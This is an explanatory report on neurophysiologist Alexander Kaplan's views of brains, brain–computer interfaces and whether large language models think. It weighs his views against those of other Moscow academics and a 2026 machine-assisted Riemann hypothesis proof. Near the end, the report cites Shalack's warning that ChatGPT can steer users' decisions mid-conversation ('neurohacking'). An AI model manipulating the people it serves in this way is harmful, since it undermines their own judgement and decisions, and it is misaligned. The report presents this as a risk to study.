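# Alexander Kaplan on ChatGPT and Large Language Models

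## Who is Alexander Kaplan, and what did he say about brains and AI before ChatGPT?

Alexander Yakovlevich Kaplan is a Russian neurophysiologist and a professor at Lomonosov Moscow State University. He builds brain–computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device, and he often explains the brain to the Russian press. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat service built on large language models, and many people began to ask whether such programs think or understand. By then Kaplan had been discussing how far a machine can connect with a brain, or resemble one, for at least a decade, and his opinions grew out of his laboratory work.

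### The laboratory and its interfaces

In an interview for Programmer Magazine's *The power of thought* (2011), Kaplan said he had worked in the human physiology department of the university's biology faculty since his student days. His early research was on the brain's electrical signals, and Math-Net.Ru's entry *Kaplan, Aleksandr Yakovlevich* includes a 1998 paper on dividing them into segments. He later founded the faculty's laboratory of neurophysiology and neural interfaces. In *Not a head, but a computer*, an article for the science site N+1, Ermolova (2019) calls it the first interface laboratory in Russia and credits Kaplan with the country's first grant for developing a neural interface.

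Nerve cells communicate electrically, and a faint trace of that activity, on the order of a millionth of a volt, reaches the surface of the head. Electroencephalography (EEG) records it through electrodes on the scalp. In *When we become cyborgs* (2019), written for the popular-science site PostNauka, Kaplan described how a computer turns this signal into commands. A rubber cap presses small metal electrodes against the skin. His laboratory could fit up to 130 of them, though eight are enough for typing. An amplifier strengthens the signal, which is otherwise too weak for a computer to accept. The computer converts the signal into numbers and compares them with examples the researchers recorded earlier while the same person imagined, for instance, moving the left or right hand. When new EEG is similar enough to one of the examples, the computer sends the matching command, such as one that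 turns a toy car.

Imagined movement suits this method because it produces a detectable change in a known part of the brain. When a person moves a hand, or only imagines moving it, nerve cells in the motor area on the opposite side of the brain become less synchronized, and a rhythm of about 10 to 20 hertz weakens there. Kaplan said that a user can give four to six commands this way.

To type, the user watches letters flash on a screen and focuses on the wanted one by silently counting its flashes. Roughly 300 milliseconds after each of those flashes, the EEG shows a positive wave called the P300. Noise hides a single wave, so the program usually averages several before it picks a letter. Ganin, Shishkin and Kaplan (2013), in *A P300-based Brain-Computer Interface with Stimuli on Moving Objects*, tested the method on nine objects moving around a screen, as in a video game. Players selected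 the right object 81% of the time when the program used three trials and 65% when it used one, compared with 11% for random guessing. Typing this way is slow. In 2019 Kaplan gave a speed of 10 characters a minute, compared with more than 90 for two fingers on a keyboard.

The project had begun with an experiment that Kaplan described to Programmer Magazine. He wanted to know whether people can control features of their own EEG, so his group linked those features to the red, green and blue settings of a computer monitor. The volunteers watched the screen change colour but were not told about the link. By Kaplan's account, their brains steered the screen towards a preferred colour without their knowledge. He published the result in 2005, and work with cars, puzzles and browsers followed. The loop between screen and brain worked without anyone having to interpret the EEG patterns, and Kaplan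 returned to that arrangement sixteen years later when he wrote about AI.

### What a large language model does

A large language model has no such connection to a brain. It is a neural network, a program made of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict text, which they cut into short pieces called tokens. They adjust the weights, often many billions of them, so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They then train it to follow instructions, using human ratings or automatic checks of its answers. To answer a question, the program turns the user's words into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats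 the calculation until the answer is complete. Newer models produce long intermediate working in the same way before they reply.

### "An improvement on a calculator"

Kaplan made his bluntest remarks on AI in an interview with ITMO News. The interview is probably from 2017, since it mentions the launch of Elon Musk's implant company Neuralink in April of that year. He said that nothing in the world yet resembled artificial intelligence, and that existing systems were a slight and "sometimes quite decent" improvement on a calculator.

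Kaplan said that the programs that had beaten world champions at chess and Go win by cheating, in the good sense of the word. The machine, he said, has all the notable games in memory and chooses a move by comparing the position with the most successful play of the past. A human player does the same with a far smaller memory, and tournaments don't allow players to consult a laptop.

This is a poor description of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its developers used records of human games to train neural networks, then had the program improve by playing against itself. During a match, it evaluated positions that weren't in any record and searched ahead from them. Kaplan could reply that all this is still calculation, but that would be a different objection, and he would need to explain what intelligence adds to calculation. The comparison with a laptop doesn't explain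 that.

Kaplan also compared the brain with computer processors. The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, each with 10,000 to 15,000 links to others, which makes around a million billion links, or synapses. The most advanced processor of the day had about 3 billion working units. Kaplan cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's finding that a synapse isn't just on or off but can take 26 different strengths, so each could hold log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. Across all the synapses, that comes to something like 600 terabytes. Kaplan distrusted such estimates because, he said, nobody knows what the brain encodes, whether letters, words or meanings, and without knowing that, one can't tell much about memory from the number of bits.

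The caution about terabytes seems right. It is less clear that graded synapses give brains a flexibility that artificial networks cannot attain, as Kaplan thought, because a weight in an artificial network is also a graded number, commonly with far more than 26 possible values. A better contrast is that the brain's synapses change all the time, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation.

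In this interview, Kaplan suggested that people probably derive words from meanings and not from letters, and he invited his audience to finish a sentence in their minds before it ended. People get ahead in this way, he said, and "machines are unable to do that". This remark has held up less well than his others in the interview, because developers train language models to continue text, and the models do it fluently. His example does not settle whether the models arrive at the next word through meaning, as he believed people do.

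### A code with no key

Kaplan's doubts about machines that read or copy brains are older and better grounded, because he had spent years trying to extract information from the EEG. In January 2012 he spoke at a seminar on the philosophy of AI at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow. In the abstract of that talk, *Технологии визуализации активности мозга (ЭЭГ, ЭМГ, МРТ и др.)* (2012), or "Technologies for visualising brain activity", he asked whether different conscious impulses can change the EEG in a regular way, so that each has its own recognisable pattern. A handful of impulses can, and brain-computer interfaces depend on this, but Kaplan doubted that it was true of thoughts in general. He drew on the neurobiologist John Donoghue's observation that information as complex as the content of a book involves a great many cells over large areas of the brain. Kaplan reasoned that recovering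 the book with instruments would mean collecting it from hundreds of millions or billions of cells, and he concluded that "mind reading" might be impossible in principle.

"Billions of cells" is weak grounds for "impossible in principle", since a large number is a practical obstacle and a partial sample might reveal a good deal. By 2019 Kaplan had a stronger argument. He told Ermolova that the keys to the brain's signals do not exist, because what one nerve cell conveys to another depends on thousands of other cells, and their influence shifts every second with a passing thought, a stomach cramp or a gust of wind. Two computers can exchange data because they use the same addresses and formats, which a brain does not provide.

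The same problem defeats machine learning, in his view. A neural network learns to read car number plates from many examples labelled with the correct number. Researchers cannot label brain signals this way because they don't know what each one means, so the network has nothing to train on. Results at the time supported his view. Researchers could recognise no more than a dozen intentions or images from the EEG, mostly relaxation, mental effort and imagined movements. The best laboratories detected an intention to clench the right fist in at most 80 to 85% of attempts, and could tell an imagined banana from an imagined orange only slightly better than chance. According to Ermolova, neither the reliability nor the range of what they could recognise had improved in more than 15 years, despite better computers and algorithms.

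Copying a mind onto silicon fails for the same reason. Kaplan compared it to moving a picture from a flash drive to a computer without knowing the file format. The computer receives the numbers but can't turn them into a picture. This is an argument against transferring a particular person's mind, and it doesn't rule out a machine that reaches intelligent behaviour in some other way. Developers built language models in another way, by training them on text, which didn't require the neural code.

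### The paper of 2021

Kaplan applied these doubts to AI in *Brain-artificial intelligence interfaces* (2021), a plenary report in the Russian journal *Intelligent Systems. Theory and Applications*. He first claims that the mechanisms of the brain's intellectual activity remain undiscovered "in their most essential part" and that there is no general theory of the brain. Engineers who build "neuromorphic" (brain-modelled) systems therefore work from analogies, and their systems can resemble the brain only as far as the engineers understand it.

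Researchers can still compare the performance of brains and machines by giving a person and a program the same problems and marking the answers. But if Kaplan is right, they cannot compare the inner workings, because the important part of the brain's description is missing. A program's resemblance to a network of nerve cells therefore proves little about its intelligence. Confident denials that a program is intelligent are also weakened, because if nobody knows which mechanism makes a brain intelligent, nobody can inspect a program and show that the mechanism is absent.

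Kaplan's second claim is that natural intelligence has "the property of a subjective representation of reality", by which he means an inner picture of the world. He adds that science does not know how this picture is organised, what format it has or how complete it is. On this view, an intelligent being does more than return correct answers, because it draws them from its own picture of the world.

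The word "subjective" may mean only that each person has a private working model of things, such as where the keys are, what a friend believes, or what will happen if the glass tips over. Researchers could look for such a model inside a program and test for it with situations new to the program. The word may also mean that the person experiences the picture. Correct answers could not show whether a program does, because it might give the same answers without experiencing anything. Kaplan's two claims together make the second meaning especially hard to test, since he holds that the format of the representation is unknown even in humans.

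### AI as the brain's partner

Still, Kaplan was not an opponent of AI. The biology faculty's website lists two newspaper articles under his name from these years. Izvestia published *Сплести нейросети* in August 2019, with a headline about linking artificial intelligence and the human brain. Poisk published *Мозг ищет партнера. Человеку необходим искусственный интеллект* ("The brain is looking for a partner. Humans need artificial intelligence") in September 2020.

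Kaplan was already describing a partnership between people and machines in 2017, when he told ITMO News that handing some tasks to a machine would take a great load off the brain. The background was a study by Colin Pritchard, who found that deaths from neural disorders had risen between 1990 and 2010. That rise alone does not show that information overload is to blame, so the medical case for a machine partner was thin. Kaplan made the modest prediction that people would become "cybersymbs" rather than cyborgs, meaning humans living in symbiosis with an electronic assistant that has far more computing power.

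In his PostNauka article, Kaplan wrote that if an interface could one day control a processor's memory cells directly, as well as buttons and motors, outside processors might serve as a "third hemisphere" of the brain, where a person might store a hundred phone numbers. He called this close to fiction, though possible in theory. He did not want implants for healthy people, because they require surgery and, he said, last a couple of years at most. He told Ermolova that AI could help people use the brain's natural potential without electronics in the head.

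The 2021 paper describes his plan for getting there. An AI module analyses a person's EEG and guesses which mental act a pattern belongs to. It presents the guess to the person through the ordinary senses, for example on a screen. The person reacts, the module revises its guess, and they repeat this until they reach what Kaplan, in quotation marks, calls "mutual understanding". An AI system would become brain-like more by learning to communicate in this way than by copying the brain's structure.

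The plan ingeniously answers Kaplan's own objections. Nobody needs to know the brain's code, because the person and the machine develop a new one together, much as the volunteers and the coloured monitor had done. The person's reactions supply the labels that were missing when researchers tried to train networks on raw brain signals. The machine responds through the person's eyes and ears, which avoids the problem Kaplan raised in 2019 that electrical stimulation of nerve cells can train the brain only very roughly. The plan's weakness is its use of EEG. Feedback can help the machine interpret the patterns that reach the scalp, but it cannot recover those that don't, and in 2019 Kaplan had counted no more than a dozen recognisable states.

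## Does Kaplan believe that language models think or understand?

Kaplan's own words don't yet answer this question. Searches found no interviews or talks he gave from December 2022 on, so this report has no remark about ChatGPT to quote or compare with his earlier opinions. An interview may well exist, because Kaplan often speaks to the press and the searches covered few Russian outlets by name. The latest text found in which he discusses machine intelligence is his 2021 paper.

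In that paper, Kaplan ascribed a subjective representation of reality to natural intelligence and held that some of the brain's mechanisms are undiscovered. Someone who accepts both premises might deny that language models think, but could mean that models experience nothing, that they lack functional understanding (the ability to use information correctly in new situations), or that they work differently from brains. A model might lack experience and still have functional understanding. Kaplan's premises alone don't establish any of these three claims. Even if natural intelligence has a subjective representation of reality, an artificial one might not need it.

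### Experience

Blindsight, a condition that occurs in people with damage to the primary visual cortex, shows that a person can use visual information without consciously experiencing it. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT спілкується як людина, але не думає* (2026), or "ChatGPT communicates like a human but does not think", these patients say they see nothing, yet they can guess very accurately which way an object is moving or what emotion a face in a photograph expresses. Vanessa Hadid, a psychology researcher in Montreal, and colleagues there and at Johns Hopkins University use the condition to explain chatbots, which can give apt answers without, in the researchers' view, experiencing anything.

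The comparison shows that accurate responses are poor evidence of experience, but it does not show that chatbots have none, so it supports less than the headline claims. It also gives no reason to deny that chatbots think, since blindsight patients' brains are plainly using information from their eyes. Researchers know that a blindsight patient lacks the experience of seeing because the patient tells them so, and the patient usually knows what ordinary sight is like. A chatbot's report about itself is much weaker evidence, whether it affirms or denies experience, because the model learned from human writing how people talk about experience.

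### Thinking without consciousness

Igor Mikhailov works at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, where Kaplan gave his 2012 talk on mind reading. In *Do Large Language Models Think?*, Mikhailov (2026) argues that consciousness is neither necessary for thinking nor a sufficient test of it. He doesn't mention Kaplan, but his argument helps test which conclusions Kaplan's premises can support.

Mikhailov starts from a 1712 letter in which the philosopher Leibniz described music as arithmetic that the soul performs without knowing it is counting. The listener enjoys the chord but has no access to the calculation. Leibniz later imagined a brain enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor could inspect all the machinery without finding anything that explained perception. So thinkers cannot observe the mechanism behind their own experience, and someone who inspects the mechanism will not find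 the experience there. Mikhailov traces the same idea through the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who treated perception as unconscious inference, to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in whose theory the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and consciousness receives only the most probable interpretation.

If thinking differs from how it feels to the thinker, then "I know what thinking is, because I do it" is no evidence of whether a machine thinks. Mikhailov would ask which computations are necessary and sufficient for what people call thinking, and whether a given program performs them.

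Kaplan makes a good case against introspection as a test. His case that thinking can occur without consciousness is weaker, because the historical examples all come from conscious beings. They show that people do much of their thinking without noticing it, which is compatible with the view that thinking needs a conscious subject to receive the results. Kaplan's talk of a subjective representation would fit that view, but he would then have to explain what the subject contributes.

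### Functional understanding

Mikhailov holds that language models understand in the functional sense. The best-known argument against this view is the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions for manipulating the symbols. The man gives good answers without understanding them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Mikhailov replies that the man is only one part of the system, and that a Chinese speaker understands the language even though no single nerve cell in their brain does.

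Searle had anticipated the reply. He argued that if the man memorised the instructions and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not know what the symbols mean. This is a serious objection if understanding must include a felt grasp of meaning. It has less force against functional understanding, which is a matter of what the system can do. But Mikhailov's reply only removes an objection to the idea that machines can understand. Showing that a particular model understands requires looking at how it performs.

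Grammar provides some of that evidence. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that statistics could not capture it. "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, yet the statistical models of the time would have rated both equally improbable, since neither occurred in ordinary texts. Those models predicted each word from the few words before it, so they could not connect a verb to a subject several clauses earlier. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, weighs the relevance of every earlier token to the current one. It produces correctly nested clauses although nobody built grammatical rules into it. Mikhailov considers Chomsky's technical claim refuted in practice, and on this point he is right.

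A sceptic can reply that the model saw so many examples in training that it never has to apply a rule to a new case. Researchers have tried to settle this with artificial tasks such as SCAN and COGS, which require a model to combine learned rules in ways that were missing from its training. Mikhailov describes the results as mixed, since transformers do far better than earlier networks but still fail on some classes of problem. The two papers he cites for these tests date from 2018 and 2020, and the first studied recurrent networks, an older design, so they are weak evidence about current models. He also notes that when a model has trained on an enormous body of text, nobody can be sure that a test item is new to it in meaning as well as in wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the training data.

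Kaplan suggested in 2017 that people derive words from meanings, and Mikhailov's account of word meaning comes closest to that concern. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, in effect a point in a space of many dimensions, and training moves tokens with related meanings close together. "Apple" gets its place from its relations to words such as "fruit", "garden", "Newton" and "bite". A person also knows an apple's taste, smell and weight in the hand, and may remember a particular tree. Mikhailov regards this as a difference in how words connect to things, not as an absence of understanding.

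One could answer from Kaplan's premises that the taste and the tree belong to the inner picture of the world, and that the model has only the traces they left in text. This answer works best against a model trained on text alone, but many current models also learn from images and sound. People blind from birth can reason soundly about colours they know only from what others have told them, so direct experience of a thing is not the only way to understand the word for it. Mikhailov himself concedes that models systematically make mistakes about space, physical objects and causes, and he says that making the models larger will not remove these mistakes. He cites no test results for this, and newer models could overturn his prediction.

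### How differently brains and models work

Mikhailov's boldest claim is that brains and language models are two cases of one type of computation, which he calls the hierarchical reduction of uncertainty. For the brain he relies on Friston's theory, in which the brain minimises a quantity called variational free energy. One standard way to write it is

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

Here o is the sensory input, s is the hidden state of the world that produced it, and q(s) is the brain's current guess about s. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that guess is from the best one given the input. The last term is large when the input is surprising. The brain can lower F by improving its guess, or by acting on the world so that the input better matches what it predicted.

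For the language model, Mikhailov points to attention, the step in which a transformer weighs earlier tokens. The program scores each token in the context by comparing its list of numbers, the "key", with a list for the current token, the "query". It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to mix in information from those tokens. Mikhailov sees the same operation in both cases, which is to repeatedly refine a representation by reducing the mismatch between prediction and input.

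The parallel is loose because attention measures how well tokens match one another, not how well a prediction matches what came next. Training does make that second comparison, so the likeness to Friston's account of the brain is easier to defend there. Mikhailov also argues that people could not reason with language models, correct them and disagree with them productively unless the two kinds of intelligence were related. But developers trained the models on human writing, including arguments and corrections, which already explains much of why these exchanges work.

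Kaplan's premise about undiscovered mechanisms is his best reply to Mikhailov. Predictive coding is the part of the theory in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the errors. It is a hypothesis, so nobody can yet say with confidence that the brain belongs to the same type as a transformer, but Kaplan's premise also means that he can't rule it out.

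Some differences between brains and language models are clear without a complete theory of the brain, and Mikhailov sorts them into four levels: energy, computation, meaning and time. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large model takes megawatts for weeks. A nerve cell fires only when its voltage passes a threshold, so most nerve cells are silent at any moment, whereas a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for every token, however trivial. Brain tissue also stores and processes information in the same place, while transformers run on hardware that separates memory from processing.

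The brain and a language model also learn differently. In predictive coding, each level of the brain constantly corrects itself from its own errors. A language model learns by backpropagation, which carries the error at the output back through the whole network. Its weights are fixed during a conversation, so it has only the temporary memory of its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. The brain, by contrast, compresses its past into summaries on scales from milliseconds to decades.

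Mikhailov links models' fixed weights and lack of a body to hallucinations, the false statements they make with confidence. A person who expects a step that isn't there stumbles and corrects the expectation. A model that only continues text has no such check, and Mikhailov considers some false statements statistically inevitable.

Several of these contrasts depend on how developers run the models. Even if the calculation per token is fixed, a model that works through a hard problem at length produces more tokens and so calculates more. A model that runs code and reads the error message can check its guesses, and Mikhailov allows that an "agentic" system, which acts and observes the results, has a means of verification. The AI module in Kaplan's 2021 plan would also be able to check its guesses, using the person's reactions.

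Mikhailov leaves open whether reducing uncertainty without embodied checking is enough to count as thinking. If an error message or a person's reaction can serve as the check, some language models already have part of what he thought might be missing. Anyone who insists that a living body is necessary would have to explain what it adds.

Research on vision gives more direct evidence that brains and artificial networks can work differently even when they seem to match. Neuroscientists use networks trained to recognise objects as models of the visual system, because activity inside the networks predicts activity in the brain areas that recognise objects. Kohitij Kar, who led a study at York University in Canada, found that even networks that predict brain activity very accurately may rely on internal processes the brain doesn't have, as the Ukrainian science site Futuro reports. Researchers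 had mostly tested how well networks predict brain activity. "Reverse predictivity" measures how well brain activity predicts the activity of a network's units. A network can do well on the first test and badly on the second if it has the features needed to predict brain activity along with many that the brain lacks.

The York team studied vision models, not language models. But researchers make the same one-way comparison with language models when they use a model's internal activity to predict the brain responses of people reading or listening, and a good score there leaves the same doubt. The finding also weakens Mikhailov's inference that successful conversation implies a shared way of working. It fits Kaplan's warning in 2021 that engineers who imitate the brain are working from analogies. It doesn't count against functional understanding, because a program could use information correctly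 by a method that no brain uses.

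## How close to human intelligence does Kaplan place language models, and what does he caution the public about?

Kaplan is not known to have estimated how close language models come to human intelligence or forecast when a machine might reach it. His only known talk from the ChatGPT period is a lecture to Moscow State University's faculty of computational mathematics and cybernetics. *Moskovsky Komsomolets* (2026) reported in June that he spoke mainly about perception and his research on Buddhist monks, but also contrasted brains with computers.

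### The brain as a reconstructor

Kaplan told his audience that he and they did not see each other in physical reality. He asked them to imagine a girl standing in front of them. The eye projects her image onto the retina, a layer of 126 million light-sensitive cells, and up to that point a physical picture exists. The optic nerve then carries only electrical impulses to the back of the brain and other areas, so no pattern of light and shade arrives there. Smell and touch also break up into impulses. Kaplan said that nobody can put the impulses back together and added, "This is not mathematical code in a computer!"

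He also argued that there are too few impulses to rebuild such a rich scene accurately, so they provide a frame and the brain imagines the rest.

The optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, or one for every 126 receptors, so a great deal of detail must be lost between the eye and the brain. That alone doesn't prove that the brain imagines anything, because neighbouring points in a scene are usually alike, and a compressed photograph can lose most of its data and still look the same. The blind spot is better evidence for Kaplan's view. There are no receptors where the nerve leaves the eye, yet people who close the other eye see no hole in the scene.

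Kaplan's contrast between the brain and computers works for a stored photograph, which a program can restore exactly by following the file format, but it works less well for neural networks. An image generator can fill in a missing part of a photograph from patterns it learned in training, and a language model can continue half a story. Both produce something plausible from incomplete information rather than recovering an original. This is close to what Kaplan says the brain does, though they may do it by quite different means.

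Researchers have also partly reconstructed pictures from brain activity. They show volunteers thousands of photographs in an MRI scanner, train a program to match the scans to the photographs, and use an image generator to turn new scans into pictures. The results often show the right kind of object in roughly the right place, with invented details. Because the researchers choose the photographs, they have the labels that Kaplan said in 2019 were missing for brain signals. The scans measure blood flow rather than single impulses, so the method doesn't decode the signals he was describing. Still, "nobody can put them back together" is too strong if a rough likeness counts. The invented details fit his idea of a frame that something else has to fill.

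### What would count as human-level?

Of Kaplan's known works, the 2021 paper comes closest to defining intelligence. In it, Kaplan called the human brain the "generic" object for determining what an intelligent system is, including an artificial one.

That gives him a standard, but no way yet to measure a machine against it. If the brain's most essential mechanisms are undiscovered, as he holds, nobody can say how many of them a language model has. A forecast of human-level intelligence would then be as much a guess about brain research as about AI. His premises also don't support a forecast that machines will never reach that level.

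Many forecasters define human-level intelligence as performing as well as a person across most mental tasks, which researchers can measure without a theory of the brain. A program could meet this standard while Kaplan's question about its inner picture remained open, so forecasts that use this definition aren't directly comparable with forecasts that use Kaplan's.

In the lecture, Kaplan described the "I" as the one who can feel and think, and placed all these thoughts and feelings exclusively in a "subjective field". This suggests that by 2026 he took a "subjective" representation of reality to be one that someone experiences, whereas in 2021 he could have meant just a private working model of the world. But he was defining the self, not intelligence, so it doesn't follow that a system without a self can't reason.

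### Which of his limits can a test settle?

Kaplan's known claims concern the limits of machines and what brains have that machines may lack. Evidence can settle some of these claims more fully than others.

| Claim | What could settle it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can't anticipate the end of a sentence (2017) | Giving a program unfinished sentences | False: language models do this fluently |
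| Game programs win by comparing positions with past games (2017) | Examining how they choose moves in new positions | False of AlphaGo, even when he said it |
| Nobody can reassemble a picture from nerve impulses (2026) | Comparing reconstructions with what volunteers saw | Rough likenesses from brain scans; no exact recovery |
| The brain's essential mechanisms of intellect are undiscovered (2021) | Progress in neuroscience, not tests of language models | No accepted general theory of the brain |
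| Natural intelligence has a subjective representation of reality (2021) | Tests of new situations, if this means a working model; no agreed test, if it means experience | Open for machines in the second sense |

Kaplan's 2017 remark that nothing yet resembled artificial intelligence doesn't fit in the table, because whether it is true depends on what counts as a resemblance. The remark is badly out of date if resemblance means similar performance, but if it means having the brain's mechanisms, Kaplan can't show that he was right, given his own premises.

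### A claim about reasoning, and a proof

Kaplan is not known to have said that language models can't reason or create anything new. Vladimir Shalack, of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, made a claim of this kind in *Exposing Illusions* (2024). He reported research on ChatGPT from the summer of 2023 and concluded that the program could not correctly model even the simplest conceptual reasoning. He blamed fundamental limitations of the underlying language model, which he said more training could not correct.

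Shalack's definition of intelligence is easier to test than Kaplan's. Shalack starts from the activities that set humans apart from other animals. He thinks humans are intelligent because they add conceptual thinking to pattern recognition, self-learning and purposeful behaviour, which in his view don't set them apart on their own. Conceptual thinking is the ability to represent things in language and use them in reasoning, so an examiner can test for it by giving a program some concepts and checking whether it draws correct conclusions from them.

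The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very demanding case of this. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers s and ask where it equals zero. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can be from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays below a constant times √x · log x.

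Computers had checked enormous numbers of zeros without finding an exception. But there are infinitely many zeros, so no amount of checking could prove the hypothesis. A proof has to derive the result for all of them from the definitions, and no earlier proof existed for a program to copy.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so fluent wording could not have helped a faulty argument pass. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann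 Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

This refutes Shalack's general claim that the limitation is built into large language models and that training can't remove it. Claude is a large language model with further training, and it contributed to a correct chain of conceptual reasoning far beyond the simplest kind. The proof doesn't contradict his observations of ChatGPT in 2023, which may have been accurate, but he was wrong to treat the failures of one system at one time as permanent.

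Shalack could reply that a human and a proof checker did the important part. Alpöge did guide the approach, so the model didn't work alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The checker can reject bad steps, but someone or something else has to find the correct ones.

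Shalack also objects that neural networks can't explain the reasoning behind their conclusions, which makes the conclusions hard to verify. In mathematics, Lean avoids this problem by checking the finished proof, so nobody has to know how the network produced it. The original proof ran to 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. A person could hardly have read it all, but its correctness is not in doubt. No such checker exists for a recommendation to close a factory or reject a loan, so Shalack's objection still largely applies there.

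The proof barely weakens Kaplan's 2021 position. A correct proof doesn't show whether Claude experienced anything while working on it, or whether its calculations resemble those of a mathematician's brain. It also doesn't establish human-level intelligence across most mental tasks, since a system may do brilliant mathematics and still make poor judgements elsewhere. It does rule out one argument that someone might build on his ideas, that a machine must have human-like inner experience before it can produce original reasoning. Claude either produced the proof without such experience or has it, and either possibility would be a problem for anyone who uses a lack of inner experience to explain what language models can't do.

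### Uses and dangers

Most of the applications Kaplan is known to welcome involve AI as a partner for the brain, the idea behind his 2020 article in *Poisk*. In the lecture he described switching on a television by thought. The user calls up a mental image connected with the television, and a program detects the image's trace in the EEG and sends the command. *Moskovsky Komsomolets* adds that pilots' simulators and new means of communication could work in much the same way.

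All this depends on finding the trace, and Kaplan said in 2019 that even the best laboratories could rarely do so for imagined objects. In the lecture he said that a program's accuracy also depends on how clearly the user can form the image. His experiments with students suggest that only 30% of people are good at manipulating images in their minds. He went to Buddhist monasteries because he regards the monks as "ideal test subjects". If he is right about the 30%, a device that works for a monk may work poorly for most buyers, and better software may not fix this.

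That is a caution about brain–computer interfaces. In his known remarks, Kaplan doesn't explain what he thinks people misread in a chatbot's fluent answers, and he takes no position on the dangers of language models or on regulation. Other Moscow academics have been more explicit. Shalack warns that ChatGPT can push users towards particular decisions during a conversation, which he calls "neurohacking". He considers this a serious threat where managers use neural networks to make decisions. Better reasoning would not remove the danger, since a more capable program might also be more persuasive.

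Vyacheslav Dubynin, a professor of physiology in Kaplan's faculty, warned that when people delegate too much to AI, centres in the cortex become less able to form stable groupings for solving hard problems. The Moskva news agency (2026) reported his warning under a headline that translates as "Delegating tasks to AI may weaken the brain within a few weeks". Dubynin gave the example of the default mode network, a set of connected brain areas that is especially active when a person turns from outside tasks to memories and reflection. Overuse of AI could impair this network's deeper creative work.

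Dubynin thinks the risk is greatest for children and young people, whom he called "natural intelligences" that have not yet formed a complex enough inner picture of the world. Excessive use might slow the growth of their general and emotional intelligence and weaken their arithmetic, reading, writing and ability to recognise fakes. Kaplan uses a very similar phrase about an inner picture, but Dubynin treats it as something a person builds through effort and can fail to build.

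Researchers could test the claim about weeks by randomly assigning people to solve hard problems with or without AI, then testing everyone without it a month later. If the AI group did worse, retesting them after some practice would show whether the loss was lasting or they were merely rusty. Researchers would also need brain recordings to support the claim about the cortex, because a lower score could have several causes.

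Dubynin advises people to give AI only routine work and to keep creative tasks and decisions for themselves. Kaplan said in 2017 that machines could take a load off the brain. This is compatible with Dubynin's advice if the load is routine, but not if it includes hard thinking, because Dubynin believes that effort keeps the brain able to solve difficult problems.
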